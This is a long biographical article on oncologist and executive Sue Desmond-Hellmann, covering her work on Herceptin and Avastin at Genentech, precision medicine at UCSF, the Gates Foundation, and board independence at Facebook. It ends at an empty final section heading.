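# Sue Desmond-Hellmann: oncologist, health leader and OpenAI director

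## Medical training and the development of targeted cancer drugs

Sue Desmond-Hellmann (born 1958) is an American oncologist who has run drug development at a biotechnology company, led a university and headed one of the world's largest charitable foundations. In March 2024 she joined the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She made her name at Genentech, a biotechnology company near San Francisco, in the years when it brought out the cancer drugs Herceptin and Avastin. Her main posts were these:

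| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| From 1982 | Resident, chief resident and oncology fellow, University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) |
| 1989–1991 | Visiting faculty, Uganda Cancer Institute |
| Early 1990s | Private oncology practice, Kentucky |
| Until 1995 | Cancer research at Bristol-Myers Squibb, where she led the Taxol project |
| 1995–2009 | Genentech: clinical scientist, chief medical officer (from 1996), executive vice president (from 1999), president of product development (from 2004) |
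| 2009–2014 | Chancellor, UCSF |
| 2013–2019 | Director, Facebook |
| 2014–2020 | Chief executive, Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation |
| From 2020 | Director, Pfizer |
| From 2021 | Member, President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology |
| From March 2024 | Director, OpenAI |

### AIDS, Berkeley and Uganda

Desmond-Hellmann grew up in Reno and earned her first degree and her medical degree at the University of Nevada. In 1982 she moved to UCSF for her residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. US health officials had reported the first AIDS cases a year earlier, and nobody had yet identified the virus. In *Scaling biotech and improving global health* (2025), an interview with the physician Peter Attia on the podcast The Drive, she recalls wearing a gown, gloves, mask and cap, as if for surgery, with her first AIDS patients. She remembers feeling more sad than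 afraid.

The epidemic also led her to work on Kaposi's sarcoma, a purple tumour of the skin. It had been rare, but in people whose immune systems HIV had destroyed, it was common and could spread to the lungs and stomach. The marks were so visible that everyone the patient met could recognise the diagnosis. After a year as chief resident, in which she found that she liked managing people, she trained in oncology and became the cancer specialist for the AIDS clinic at UCSF's university hospital.

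In between, she earned a master's degree in public health at Berkeley as a fallback. She had meant to study how hepatitis B causes liver cancer, but the mentor she was counting on never came to San Francisco, and she did not want to lose the year. She thought she would become a cancer epidemiologist, but instead she used her statistical training in drug development. She points out that running a clinical trial has a lot in common with epidemiology.

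In 1989 she and her husband, the infectious disease physician Nicholas Hellmann, went to Uganda for UCSF. The Rockefeller Foundation was paying for research on the spread of HIV between men and women, which many American doctors still doubted happened. He re-established a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases. She treated the adults at the Uganda Cancer Institute while a Ugandan colleague, the only other oncologist in the country by her account, treated the children. Chemotherapy was so scarce that she asked patients whether they could walk, and those who could had to wait. She wrote a paper there reporting that Kaposi's sarcoma on the soft palate, at the back of the roof of the mouth, always meant HIV, a sign that doctors could use without a laboratory. When she visited home six months after leaving San Francisco, she learned that all the patients from her old clinic had died.

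The couple had no statistician in Uganda, so they taught themselves SAS, a statistical programming language. They had published too little to sustain academic careers, and UCSF had no global health programme to employ them. They moved to Kentucky, where she spent two years in a two-person practice that saw many lung cancer patients. Then Bristol-Myers Squibb tried to recruit her husband to work on HIV drugs, but he would not come unless the company found her a job too. It had a rule against employing couples, so it took her on as a consultant and gave her the safety data for a new drug called Taxol.

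### Taxol and the limits of chemotherapy

Taxol (paclitaxel), originally a product of the yew tree, is a good example of how chemotherapy works. A dividing cell builds a scaffold of tiny protein tubes, called microtubules, to pull its two sets of chromosomes apart. Taxol locks the scaffold in place, so the cell cannot finish dividing and often dies. This heavily damages tumours, whose cells divide a lot, but it also harms other dividing cells, including the bone marrow cells that make white blood cells. Patients on Taxol therefore go through a period of severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white cells that fight bacteria. Desmond-Hellmann found that this period was short, which she thought explained why so few patients caught serious infections.

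Taxol does not dissolve in water, and the US National Cancer Institute put it aside after some patients reacted violently to the solvent used to deliver it. Bristol-Myers Squibb revived the drug by giving patients other medicines to counter the reactions. Regulators had already approved it for ovarian cancer when Desmond-Hellmann joined the company. She worked on the applications to approve it for breast cancer in the United States and Europe, became the project's leader, and saw Taxol grow into what she describes as the company's number one drug.

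A targeted therapy is a drug designed to act on a particular molecule that a tumour depends on, whether or not the cell carrying it is dividing. It should do less harm to healthy cells that have little of the molecule or little need of it. Genentech did this with antibodies, the Y-shaped proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders. Engineered cells can make an antibody that binds to one chosen protein and hardly anything else.

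In the mid-1990s many oncologists thought antibody drugs would never work against cancer. Magazines had promised "smart bombs", but results in patients had fallen short. An oncologist friend of Desmond-Hellmann's told her that an antibody was too weak to treat a solid tumour. She changed her own mind because of Rituxan (rituximab), an antibody that Genentech and the biotechnology company IDEC developed to target a protein on lymphoma cells. A colleague ran into her office to report that, after treatment with the antibody and without chemotherapy, a patient's tumour cells were breaking down faster than the kidneys could clear the debris.

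### Herceptin

Genentech hired her in 1995 to work on thrombopoietin, a protein meant to restore the blood platelets that chemotherapy destroys. The results were disappointing because platelets recovered too late and then rose too high, which put patients at risk of clots. Meanwhile, Genentech was well into developing Herceptin (trastuzumab). Jørgensen (2023), in *Twenty-five years with HER2 targeted therapy*, dates the drug's origin to 1987, when Dennis Slamon and colleagues linked extra copies of the HER2 gene to a poor outlook in breast cancer. Researchers at Genentech then made a mouse antibody that slowed such tumours, and re-engineered it so that a patient's immune system would not attack it as foreign.

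A normal cell has two copies of the HER2 gene. The cells of some breast tumours have many more, and the extra copies make them cover their surface with HER2 protein. HER2 is a receptor through which a cell takes in signals to grow, so a cell with far too much of it grows as if the signal were permanently on. Trastuzumab (Herceptin) attaches to the part of the protein outside the cell and dampens the signal. It also marks the cell for destruction by natural killer cells, a kind of white blood cell. Jørgensen thinks this second effect is more likely to be the main one, so the usual statement that Herceptin "blocks HER2" is true but probably leaves out the larger part of what the drug does.

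The decisive trial of trastuzumab began in 1995. *Use of chemotherapy plus a monoclonal antibody against HER2* (Slamon and colleagues, 2001) reported that it enrolled 469 women with metastatic breast cancer (cancer that had spread to other organs), all of whose tumours carried too much HER2. The trial randomly assigned 234 women to chemotherapy alone and 235 to chemotherapy plus trastuzumab. Women who had never had an anthracycline, an older class of chemotherapy, received one, and the rest received paclitaxel, the drug Desmond-Hellmann had just been working on.

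Adding trastuzumab to chemotherapy lengthened the median time before the cancer progressed from 4.6 to 7.4 months. Tumours shrank in 50 percent of the women who received it, compared with 32 percent of those on chemotherapy alone. Within a year, 22 percent had died, compared with 33 percent on chemotherapy alone, and median survival rose from 20.3 to 25.1 months. However, 27 percent of women who took trastuzumab with an anthracycline developed serious cardiac dysfunction, compared with 8 percent on the same chemotherapy without it. With paclitaxel, the figures were 13 percent and 1 percent. Symptoms generally improved with ordinary heart treatment, but some cases were life-threatening. In theory, a drug aimed only at tumours would not be expected to harm the heart.

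### Why the trial admitted only some patients

The trial depended on a biomarker, a measurable feature that predicts which patients a drug will help. The biomarker was the amount of HER2 in a tumour sample.

Trastuzumab cut deaths in the first year by 11 percentage points, from 33 to 22 percent, in a trial of 469 women. If Genentech had enrolled women with metastatic breast cancer regardless of HER2 status, the average benefit would have been only 2.75 points, assuming that one in four had a HER2-positive tumour, that the drug had no effect on the others, and that all of them faced the same risk without it. The number of patients needed to tell a real effect from chance grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the trial would have needed sixteen times as many women, or about 7,500. With 469, it would most likely have found a small difference indistinguishable from chance, and Genentech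 might have stopped developing a drug that worked.

Simon (2013), in *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology*, shows that if a share γ of patients test positive and the drug is useless in the rest, an unselected trial needs about 1/γ² times as many people as one limited to patients who test positive. The result is very sensitive to γ. The 2001 paper put the HER2-positive share at 25 to 30 percent, but the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen, in *Trastuzumab Herceptin for Treatment of Metastatic Breast Cancer*, gives 10 to 20 percent of new cases. At 15 percent, the multiple is 44 and the trial would need nearly 21,000 women. CURE's *Smarter Trials for Smarter Drugs* (2009) attributes a similar figure, more than 23,000, to an unnamed researcher.

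The advantage shrinks quickly if the drug also helps patients who test negative. Simon calculates that if a quarter of patients are positive and the drug is half as effective in the rest, the saving is only 2.56-fold. Selection also has a drawback, since a trial that excludes HER2-negative women cannot show whether the drug would have helped them. An earlier trial of Herceptin alone gave a hint that it worked less well at lower HER2 levels. Tumours shrank in 18 percent of women with the highest HER2 score and in 6 percent of those one step below, Jørgensen reports.

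A drug that works only in some patients also needs a test that any hospital can run. Throughout its trials, Genentech had used an in-house test that was too complicated for ordinary laboratories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the company that it would not approve Herceptin without an approved test. Genentech turned to the diagnostics firm Dako, and the two companies had to show that the results of Dako's test agreed with those of the trial test. The FDA approved Herceptin and Dako's test on September 25, 1998. Desmond-Hellmann told The Drive that failing to develop the commercial test alongside the drug was a mistake, which she attributed to inexperience. Companies now routinely develop the two together. Matching treatments to measurable differences between patients, known as precision medicine, later became her theme at UCSF.

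### Avastin

Avastin (bevacizumab) grew out of the Boston surgeon Judah Folkman's argument that a tumour cannot grow beyond the size of a small pellet without new blood vessels to feed it. Tumours get these vessels by releasing VEGF (vascular endothelial growth factor), a protein that makes nearby vessels sprout. Napoleone Ferrara, a researcher at Genentech, made an antibody that works without having to touch cancer cells. It binds VEGF before the protein can act on the vessels, which makes it harder for the tumour to develop a blood supply.

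Healthy tissue also uses VEGF, which made the first human dose worrying. The day before, Gwen Fyfe, who ran the programme, told Desmond-Hellmann that her nightmare was the patient's blood vessels falling apart. The vessels stayed intact, as the animal studies had suggested they would.

The harder problem was deciding whom to treat with Avastin. Herceptin's biology determined which patients it could help, but Desmond-Hellmann recalls that Avastin could have been tested in almost any cancer. Kidney cancer was the strongest candidate because VEGF plays a central part in it, but the company could not work out how to run a good trial. It tested the drug in women with advanced breast cancer who had run out of other treatments, partly because three out of four women with breast cancer could not benefit from Herceptin. The trial failed, and the company's share price fell.

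A trial in colorectal cancer revived bevacizumab's prospects. Hurwitz, Fehrenbacher and colleagues (2004), in *Bevacizumab plus irinotecan, fluorouracil, and leucovorin for metastatic colorectal cancer*, randomly assigned 813 patients with untreated metastatic disease to standard chemotherapy with either bevacizumab (402 patients) or a placebo (411). Median survival was 20.3 months with the drug and 15.6 without it, and the risk of death at any given time was about a third lower with the drug. The cancer took 10.6 months to progress in patients given bevacizumab, compared with 6.2 in the placebo group. Tumours shrank in 44.8 percent of patients on the drug and 34.8 percent of those on the placebo. Severe high blood pressure was more common with bevacizumab (11 percent, compared with 2.3 percent), but doctors managed it easily.

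The 4.7-month gain in median survival is almost the same as Herceptin's 4.8 months, but unlike with Herceptin, no test could identify which colon cancer patients were benefiting, so doctors had to give the drug to all of them. The gain could reflect a modest benefit for nearly everyone or a large one for a few.

### "The first gene-targeted cancer drugs"

Herceptin and Avastin are antibodies that bind proteins, though short biographies of Desmond-Hellmann often call them the first gene-targeted cancer drugs. "Gene-targeted" is fair shorthand for Herceptin, because extra copies of a gene produce the excess HER2 it targets, and a patient's tumour must show that excess before treatment makes sense. The phrase fits Avastin badly, because tumours do not need a fault in the VEGF gene to make its target, VEGF, and the colon cancer trial did not select patients by any genetic test. Desmond-Hellmann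 made the same distinction when she told The Drive that VEGF is too widespread to count as targeted in the sense that HER2 is. Avastin is a targeted therapy in the broader sense of a drug built to act on one molecule. "First" is also doubtful, because Rituxan reached the market in 1997, a year before Herceptin.

The biographies are also imprecise about her role. UCSF's *Sue Desmond-Hellmann, MD, MPH* credits her with "leading the development" of both drugs, and the programme page at Peter Attia MD says she led the development of Herceptin. Development here means taking a candidate drug through trials and regulatory approval, but a reader could easily mistake it for invention. Slamon, Axel Ullrich and Michael Shepard received the 2019 Lasker Award for Herceptin. The first human trials started in 1992, and she joined Genentech as a clinical scientist three years later, the year the decisive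 trial began. She was chief medical officer when the FDA approved the drug.

Desmond-Hellmann was involved with Avastin from the first patient, but the antibody was Ferrara's and the programme was Fyfe's. The paper by Hurwitz and colleagues lists both of them among its fifteen authors, but not her. Timmerman Report's *Career Arc of a Biotech Leader* (2021) places her on the leadership team that developed Rituxan, Herceptin and Avastin, which is probably about right. Her contribution was to decide, with others, which trials to run and in which patients, and to answer for the results. Those decisions mattered a great deal because the company had a promising antibody but no obvious patients for it.

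### Avastin's price, the FDA and the sale to Roche

Desmond-Hellmann says that before Avastin, she had never read of a patient being unable to afford a Genentech drug. Before the breast cancer results came out, a newspaper headline about whether patients could afford Avastin shocked her. Attia, then a medical student, recalls treatment costing about $100,000 and Britain's National Health Service refusing to cover it. Both recalled the survival gain in colon cancer as eight months, but the trial found 4.7, so their figure makes the drug seem better value for money than it was.

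Genentech held that no patient should go without its drugs for lack of money, and it ran assistance programmes to that end. Desmond-Hellmann concedes that these programmes did not help patients in Britain or reduce the total cost. The executive committee began to spend more time on pricing, but her account does not mention a price cut.

The dispute over Avastin for breast cancer was about whether it worked well enough. In February 2008, while Desmond-Hellmann was still in charge of product development, the FDA approved the drug for use with paclitaxel in HER2-negative metastatic breast cancer. This was an accelerated approval, a provisional licence based on early evidence. In the supporting trial, adding Avastin had delayed the disease's progression by more than five months without clearly lengthening life. Further trials found a shorter delay and again no gain in survival, along with serious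 side effects such as bleeding and high blood pressure. In November 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the breast cancer approval, but Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers.

Genentech had opposed this at a public hearing, arguing that some women did benefit and that the approval should stand while it ran another trial. After the decision, the company said it was disappointed but would still run the trial and look for a biomarker to identify the women who benefited most. The drug seemed to help some patients a good deal, but the candidate biomarker, the level of VEGF in the blood, did not identify them, and Genentech never found anything that did.

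By then Desmond-Hellmann had left Genentech more than two years earlier. The Swiss drug company Roche, which had long owned a majority of Genentech's shares, bought the rest for about $47 billion in March 2009, after Genentech's independent directors had turned down a lower offer. She calls it a hostile takeover and a "squeeze out", the business term for forcing out minority shareholders, and says Genentech's leaders did not want it. She knew at once that she would leave, and left that April. Holly Smith, who had been chief of medicine at UCSF when Desmond-Hellmann was an intern there, called to say that the chancellor was stepping down and that she should take the job. Desmond-Hellmann pointed out that she was not a professor.

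## Precision medicine at UCSF and precision public health at the Gates Foundation

In August 2009 Desmond-Hellmann became the first woman to run UCSF and its first chancellor from outside academia. Her starting salary was $450,000, down from $8 million a year at Genentech. Herceptin had shown that a drug can look nearly useless until doctors know which patients to give it to. At UCSF she helped develop a plan to apply that lesson across medicine, and at the Gates Foundation she tried to apply it to entire populations.

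Precision medicine means using molecular, environmental and clinical data to choose prevention and treatment for a patient. *Toward Precision Medicine* (2011), a National Research Council report by a committee that Desmond-Hellmann co-chaired, defines it as sorting people into groups that differ in their susceptibility to a disease, in its biology or likely course, or in their response to a treatment. Doctors then treat those who stand to benefit. This does not mean making a drug for each person, and the committee avoided the older term "personalized medicine" because people took it to promise a unique treatment for everyone.

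Precision public health means using detailed data to direct health measures to the populations and places that need them most. In *A precision approach can pinpoint the way to progress*, an opinion piece for a South African news site, Desmond-Hellmann presents it as a step beyond precision medicine, in which doctors look for the right treatment for each patient at the right time. Health ministries apply the same approach to districts and communities, choosing which measures each one needs and when.

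### The knowledge network

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had asked for a framework for a "new taxonomy" of disease based on molecular biology. The committee had sixteen members, three of them from UCSF. Desmond-Hellmann co-chaired it with Charles Sawyers, a cancer researcher at Memorial Sloan-Kettering in New York. The committee held a two-day workshop in March 2011 and published its report in November.

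They complained that medicine still classifies most diseases by symptoms and by how tissue looks under a microscope. The National Research Council compared two typical patients. A woman with breast cancer can have treatment matched to the molecular markers of her tumour. A man who develops type 2 diabetes at 40 gets a label that mainly distinguishes his illness from diabetes that starts in youth or pregnancy. His doctor will probably prescribe metformin, which has been in use for more than fifty years. In 2011, the doctor had no molecular test to show whether he would develop kidney failure or blindness.

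Classifying diseases by their symptoms can group different diseases together or separate diseases that share a cause. When researchers measured which genes were active in one lymphoma, they found that it was two diseases with different outlooks. Faults in a single gene, LMNA, cause a muscular dystrophy, a nerve disorder and premature ageing, which the standard International Classification of Diseases classifies as only distantly related.

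Lumping diseases together also costs money. The National Academies' *Report Calls for Creation of a Biomedical Research and Patient Data Network* (2011) gives the example of a lung cancer drug that shrank tumours dramatically in about 10 percent of patients. Doctors prescribed it widely, and most patients paid for it and had side effects without benefiting. Researchers later found that the patients who responded had particular mutations. In the same press release, Desmond-Hellmann complained of wasteful spending on treatments that work only in subgroups, and of research findings that take years to reach doctors.

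The committee proposed a remedy in two stages. The first was an "Information Commons", a store of data on very large numbers of patients, arranged in layers like Google Maps. One layer would hold genomes, and others would hold proteins, microbes, symptoms and the outcomes of treatment. A further layer, the "exposome", would cover everything a person is exposed to, including air pollution, diet, poor housing and discrimination. The layers would be linked by individual patient, as the layers of a digital map are linked by location. Existing databases did not allow this. As the National Research Council noted, one public database might hold the gene activity of a woman's breast tumour and another its broken chromosomes, but no outside researcher could tell that both came from the same woman.

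In the second stage, researchers would search the Commons for patterns and combine them with what biologists already knew about how diseases arise to form the "Knowledge Network of Disease". Findings that held up on testing would then go into the new classification continuously. The existing classification was due for an update every ten years, and many organisations were still using a version from 1977.

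This could help women at risk of inherited breast cancer, for example. Women with a mutation in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene have a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and some have their breasts or ovaries removed to reduce it. These genes can have many different mutations, and the risk from a given one was often uncertain because no single health organisation saw enough carriers. If researchers could compare the genes and medical histories of carriers across all health organisations, a woman could decide whether to have surgery with a reliable estimate of her risk.

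The committee thought such data would be affordable only if hospitals collected them during routine care, which meant patients would have to let strangers study their records. It considered privacy the central issue in the plan and suggested an encrypted store that would release more or less detail depending on who was asking and why. It did not design the network or estimate its cost, but suggested that agencies could redirect money they were already spending. Sawyers compared the project to a cathedral, which one generation begins and another completes.

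### Do genes predict common diseases?

The obvious objection to precision medicine is that genes predict rather little about most common diseases. Khoury and Galea (2016) pointed out in the medical journal JAMA that the promise of precision medicine is to find predictors that can guide treatment or prevention, while the causes of common diseases are "extraordinarily complex".

Some invented but realistic numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that 10 percent of people without a certain gene variant develop a disease, and that the variant raises the risk by a fifth, to 12 percent. A doctor who gave preventive treatment to 100 carriers would be treating 88 people who would not have developed the disease anyway. If half the population carries the variant, 45 percent of cases will occur in people without it. HER2 is a far better guide to which patients Herceptin can help than such a variant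 is to who will develop the disease.

The committee acknowledged that large genetic studies had mostly found modest effects, and that the genes then linked to asthma left most of the inherited risk unexplained, so it added the exposome. Keith Yamamoto, a committee member and UCSF's vice chancellor for research, makes the same argument in the Coalition for the Life Sciences' *Dr. Keith R. Yamamoto, Vice Chancellor for Research, UCSF*. He says genomes are powerful determinants but cannot predict disease by themselves, so researchers have to combine them with physiological, social and environmental data.

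This reply amounts to conceding the objection and proposing research to address it. Adding more kinds of data does not guarantee better predictions. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of patients, so many apparent patterns will be due to chance. The committee's insistence on testing every finding before doctors use it was therefore essential. The objection is much stronger against predicting which healthy people will get diabetes or heart disease than against choosing a treatment for someone who is already ill, particularly with cancer, where a single mutation can drive the tumour.

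### The Precision Medicine Initiative

President Barack Obama announced the Precision Medicine Initiative in his State of the Union address in January 2015. He proposed spending $215 million in the first year. In a budget table presented by Kathy Hudson of the NIH, $130 million of this goes to a study of at least a million volunteers, $70 million to cancer research, and the rest to the FDA and the government's health IT office. The volunteers would give blood and other samples, have their genomes sequenced when costs allowed, and let researchers link the results to their medical records.

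The initiative's million-person study looks a lot like the Information Commons, and the National Research Council had listed a "Million American Genomes Initiative" among its suggested pilot studies. The heads of the NIH and the National Cancer Institute cited the 2011 report when they explained the initiative to doctors. Desmond-Hellmann, by then at the Gates Foundation, is listed in the working group behind the NIH's *The Precision Medicine Initiative Cohort Program* (2015), which planned the study. The group also included Rory Collins of Oxford, who led UK Biobank, a British study that had already enrolled half a million people. The 2011 report probably did a good deal to make the initiative happen, but large studies of this kind did not depend on it.

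A page on UCSF's precision medicine site credits its researchers with leading the committee that "envisioned and named precision medicine", but the committee itself wrote that others had already used the term for a very similar idea. It took most of its definition from a 2008 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which Desmond-Hellmann joined in 2021. The committee added a plan for the data and brought the name a good deal of publicity.

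Precision medicine became what UCSF (2015) calls its "overarching strategic vision", covering all four of its schools: dentistry, medicine, nursing and pharmacy. The university also held OME, a national precision medicine summit that brought together 170 leaders from health, science, technology and government, according to a UCSF brochure (2019).

### Loosening UCSF's ties to the University of California

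UCSF is one of ten campuses of the public University of California, but it teaches only the health sciences and runs large hospitals. In January 2012 Desmond-Hellmann proposed changing its relationship with the rest of the university. She projected that UCSF's finances would become unstable, and she wanted more freedom to raise money, including through partnerships with drug companies.

She approached the problem like someone used to running a business, who finds new income and removes obstacles when costs are outgrowing income. But a medical school tests drugs and teaches doctors how to use them, and it is harder to do either impartially while depending on the companies that sell them. A public campus that breaks away also becomes less answerable to the public. UCSF was still part of the University of California when she left in March 2014, and it remains so.

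### Precision public health

Desmond-Hellmann became chief executive of the Gates Foundation in May 2014. She was the first physician to lead it, and the first leader who was neither a former Microsoft executive nor a friend of the Gateses. She was soon asking how precision approaches could help people who would never have their genomes sequenced.

In June 2016 the foundation, UCSF and the White House science office held a summit in San Francisco on precision public health. In her opening remarks, printed in UCSF's *Summit Report* (2016), Desmond-Hellmann said they were meeting because precision medicine threatened to make health more unequal, in America and abroad, and because the same data and technology could be used for everyone. Nearly 6 million children under five had died in 2015, mostly because they were born into poverty. She stressed that the answer might be as simple as breastfeeding,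 if health workers knew what was killing the children.

That December she and two foundation colleagues, Scott Dowell and David Blazes, set out a programme in the journal Nature. Columbia University's *Gates Foundation Leader “Gets Real” With Precision Public Health*, an account of a lecture she gave there, lists the programme's four steps: register all births and deaths, track disease, bring in laboratory analysis, and train more people. Very little of this involves genomes. In many poor countries nobody records most deaths or their causes, so officials cannot tell where to send help.

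The economic argument is that the same money saves more lives where children face a higher risk of dying. If a health ministry could afford to protect 100,000 children with a measure that halves their risk of dying, it would save 1,000 lives in districts where 20 in every 1,000 children would otherwise die, and 4,000 in districts where 80 in every 1,000 would.

Maps can show the ministry where those districts are. In 2018 researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle mapped child growth failure across Africa in five-kilometre squares, as one of them explained in *New precision maps raise the stakes for African leaders and their communities* (2018), published by RSTMH, a British society for tropical medicine. In the Devex interview *These new maps point to the power of precision public health*, a member of the team places the maps in the same line of work as the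 institute's earlier ones of malaria and child mortality. Such maps are partly estimates, because a statistical model fills in the places that no survey reached. They also show only where children's health is poor, not why.

About 2.6 million babies a year were dying in their first month, and the foundation paid for a project called Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance, or CHAMPS, to find out why. Officials had relied largely on models and on asking grieving parents about the child's last hours, and neither method identifies an infection reliably. CHAMPS researchers instead examined tissue from the dead children. In Soweto, South Africa, they found group B streptococcus, a common bacterium, in stillborn babies. Desmond-Hellmann told her Columbia audience that a woman who had lost one baby to the infection was seven times more likely to lose the next in the same way, and that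 penicillin could prevent it.

The discovery is useful, but she made the remedy sound easier than it is. Doctors normally give penicillin for this infection during labour, which protects the newborn but comes too late for a baby that has already died in the womb. Treating only mothers who have lost a child cannot save the first child. The number of deaths treatment could prevent also depends on the absolute risk, which may still be low after a sevenfold increase.

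She also said that targeting preventive treatment at the parts of sub-Saharan Africa where HIV was most common had already cut transmission from mothers to babies by almost half in five years. The drugs certainly work, but she did not compare this result with the effect of spreading the same treatment more evenly, which would be needed to show that the targeting mattered too.

### The charge of hype

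By 2018 the term had attracted critics. In the Spanish journal Revista de Occidente, Forest (2018) found it somewhat ironic that public health officials, including Desmond-Hellmann, were pleading for recognition of "precision" public health, because theirs was the one field of health that had long divided populations into groups and used data to make decisions. He has a point, since registering deaths and tracking disease are among the oldest tasks in public health. But he acknowledged that precision medicine's excessive emphasis on genes and drugs gave them a reason.

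The same year, Merlin Chowkwanyun, Ronald Bayer and Sandro Galea described precision public health as "between novelty and hype" in the title of a Perspective in The New England Journal of Medicine. Critics who see hype worry that a focus on individual and biological risks will draw attention and money away from the social conditions that make people ill. Galea had also co-written the JAMA article on the limits of precision medicine. His co-author on that article, Muin Khoury of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), took a more favorable view of precision public health and spoke at the San Francisco summit.

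CDC's *From Precision Medicine to Precision Public Health*, a post on the agency's blog, argues that "precision" is no more superfluous for populations than for patients. Its best example is pathogen genomics, the reading of microbes' genomes to track how an outbreak spreads. The post quotes Chowkwanyun himself as saying that leaving such tools unused "strikes me as unambitious". It also acknowledges that they achieve little when health departments are overwhelmed. A later review by Megan Roberts and colleagues, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Precision public health in the era of genomics and big data*, goes further and describes these approaches as becoming a mainstay of public health.

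Desmond-Hellmann rejected the word "buzzword" in her Columbia lecture, and her best evidence was a study in Cincinnati. Researchers there mapped the homes of children who kept returning to the emergency room with asthma, and found that many lived in subsidised housing with a record of violations, often for mould. Lawyers then pushed the landlords to clean up, and asthma rates fell. The study counters the claim that precision has to mean genes, but it also supports the critics, because the map only identified the buildings and removing the mould took legal pressure. A participant at the San Francisco summit had raised the same problem, asking of someone who finds a neighbourhood with a lot of asthma, "what do you do? Who do you tell? Who cares?"

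Better data cannot remove an older objection. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that many people at low risk can produce more illness than a few people at high risk. If a tenth of the children in the imaginary ministry's country live in districts where 80 in 1,000 die, and the rest live where 20 in 1,000 do, the dangerous districts account for 8 deaths per 1,000 children nationwide and the others for 18. So 69 percent of the deaths happen outside the districts a precise programme would target. Targeting is still the best use of a small budget, but it is a poor substitute for clean water or decent clinics everywhere, and a government might be tempted to treat it as one.

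The summit did little to settle what the term meant. Of those attending, 41 percent came from medicine and 22 percent from public health and community groups combined. In a session on defining precision public health, clinicians and academics disagreed with public health practitioners, and they compromised on a third name, "Precision Health". The charge of hype is fair to the label, but less fair to Desmond-Hellmann's own programme, which was mostly about counting deaths and finding their causes.

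### A drug developer, an admission and a departure

In her closing remarks at the summit, Desmond-Hellmann described what the foundation called "market failure," in which companies leave a problem alone because they see no way to make money from it. Foundations usually respond by giving grants, or by backing arrangements such as tiered pricing, under which poor countries pay less. Under her, the foundation also created its own drug developer, the Gates Medical Research Institute, a nonprofit in Massachusetts that began work in 2018. According to her UCSF profile, she led the effort to launch it. The institute takes drugs and vaccines for diseases such as tuberculosis and malaria through human trials, and Desmond-Hellmann had taken drugs through human trials at Genentech.

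The institute's best-known project, a tuberculosis vaccine from the drug company GSK, shows the gap it was meant to fill. The vaccine roughly halved the disease among infected adults in a mid-sized trial. GSK licensed it to the institute in 2020, and the institute started the large final trial in 2024. The drawback is that the foundation now has its own products in a field where it also funds competing research and helps finance vaccine purchases, so it has to judge its own work against that of others.

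The other decision concerned the Common Core, a set of standards for what American pupils should know in mathematics and English at each age. The foundation had spent heavily to promote the standards, which most states adopted from 2010, but many teachers and parents came to resent them. In her 2016 annual letter, Desmond-Hellmann wrote that the foundation had underestimated the resources and support schools would need to put the standards into practice, and had missed an early chance to involve teachers, parents and communities.

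Her admission was limited to how the foundation had promoted the standards. She did not fault the standards themselves or the idea that a private foundation should promote them nationally. Most of the mistakes also dated from before her arrival, which made them easier to admit. But she was criticising a favourite project of her bosses, Bill and Melinda Gates, publicly and under her own name.

In December 2019 she announced that she would step down, giving health and family reasons. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief strategy officer, took over on February 1, 2020.

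## Independence and conflicts of interest on company boards, from Facebook to OpenAI

Desmond-Hellmann stepped down from Facebook's board five weeks before announcing that she would leave the Gates Foundation, citing her health and family both times. She had been the board's lead independent director for more than four years. An independent director is not an executive of the company and has no material tie to it, such as a job at a major supplier. Executives know the business better than any outsider, but they want to keep their jobs and pay, so a board needs members who can judge them without sharing those interests.

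A board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves major decisions such as mergers by majority vote. A single director can demand information, argue, vote against a proposal and, as a last resort, resign. Resigning works best as a threat, because a director who has left can no longer ask for anything, and her departure puts little pressure on the company unless she says why she left.

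Shareholders normally elect the directors, so a founder with most of the votes can replace any director who opposes him. He can have most of the votes without owning most of the shares. At Facebook, for example, some shares carry ten votes and others carry one. If a founder owns 10 of every 100 shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, he has 100 votes and they have 90.

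### Facebook under Mark Zuckerberg

Desmond-Hellmann joined Facebook's board on March 6, 2013, while she was chancellor of UCSF, and kept the seat when she moved to the Gates Foundation. Facebook (2013) quoted Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, praising her record of building and managing diverse organisations. In June 2015 she became lead independent director, a post that companies often create when the chief executive also chairs the board. The lead independent director usually runs the outside directors' private meetings and takes their concerns to the chairman.

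The board's hardest years followed the 2016 US presidential election, which Russian operatives had tried to influence through Facebook. In November 2018 The New York Times reported that Facebook's leaders had played down the interference. Zuckerberg and the board both objected, according to Kyiv Post's *Facebook says criticism of its Russia response is unfair*. The board conceded that the company had been too slow to spot and act on the interference, and said it had pushed management to move faster. But it said it was "grossly unfair" to suggest that executives had knowingly ignored the problem or blocked investigations.

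The statement defending Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, came from the whole board, which included both of them. It is not evidence of what Desmond-Hellmann thought or how hard she had pushed.

*Angry Facebook Shareholders Fail to Dislodge Mark Zuckerberg as Chairman* (Abril, 2019) describes Facebook's May 2019 shareholder meeting, where some investors wanted an independent chair. The investment firm Trillium Asset Management argued that the board had repeatedly seemed unable to provide oversight, and that a lead independent director was not enough. An audience member asked Desmond-Hellmann whether she would call a private board session about giving Zuckerberg's chairmanship to someone else. She said no, and that she, the company and the board were "comfortable with the current operating arrangement".

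The proposal failed, as expected. When shareholders voted on the same idea a year later, it won 63.8 percent of the votes from outside the company's leadership but 19.5 percent overall, according to Trillium's *Facebook, Inc* (2020). These figures imply that insiders cast about 69 percent of all the votes, assuming none of them voted for it.

Desmond-Hellmann could not have removed Zuckerberg as chairman against his will, because he controlled the company. But that does not explain why she declined even to discuss it, since a private session needs no shareholder votes. Directors often back a chief executive in public and press him in private, so her answer does not prove that she was content, but shareholders who looked to her for a public check on Zuckerberg did not get one.

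### Why she left Facebook

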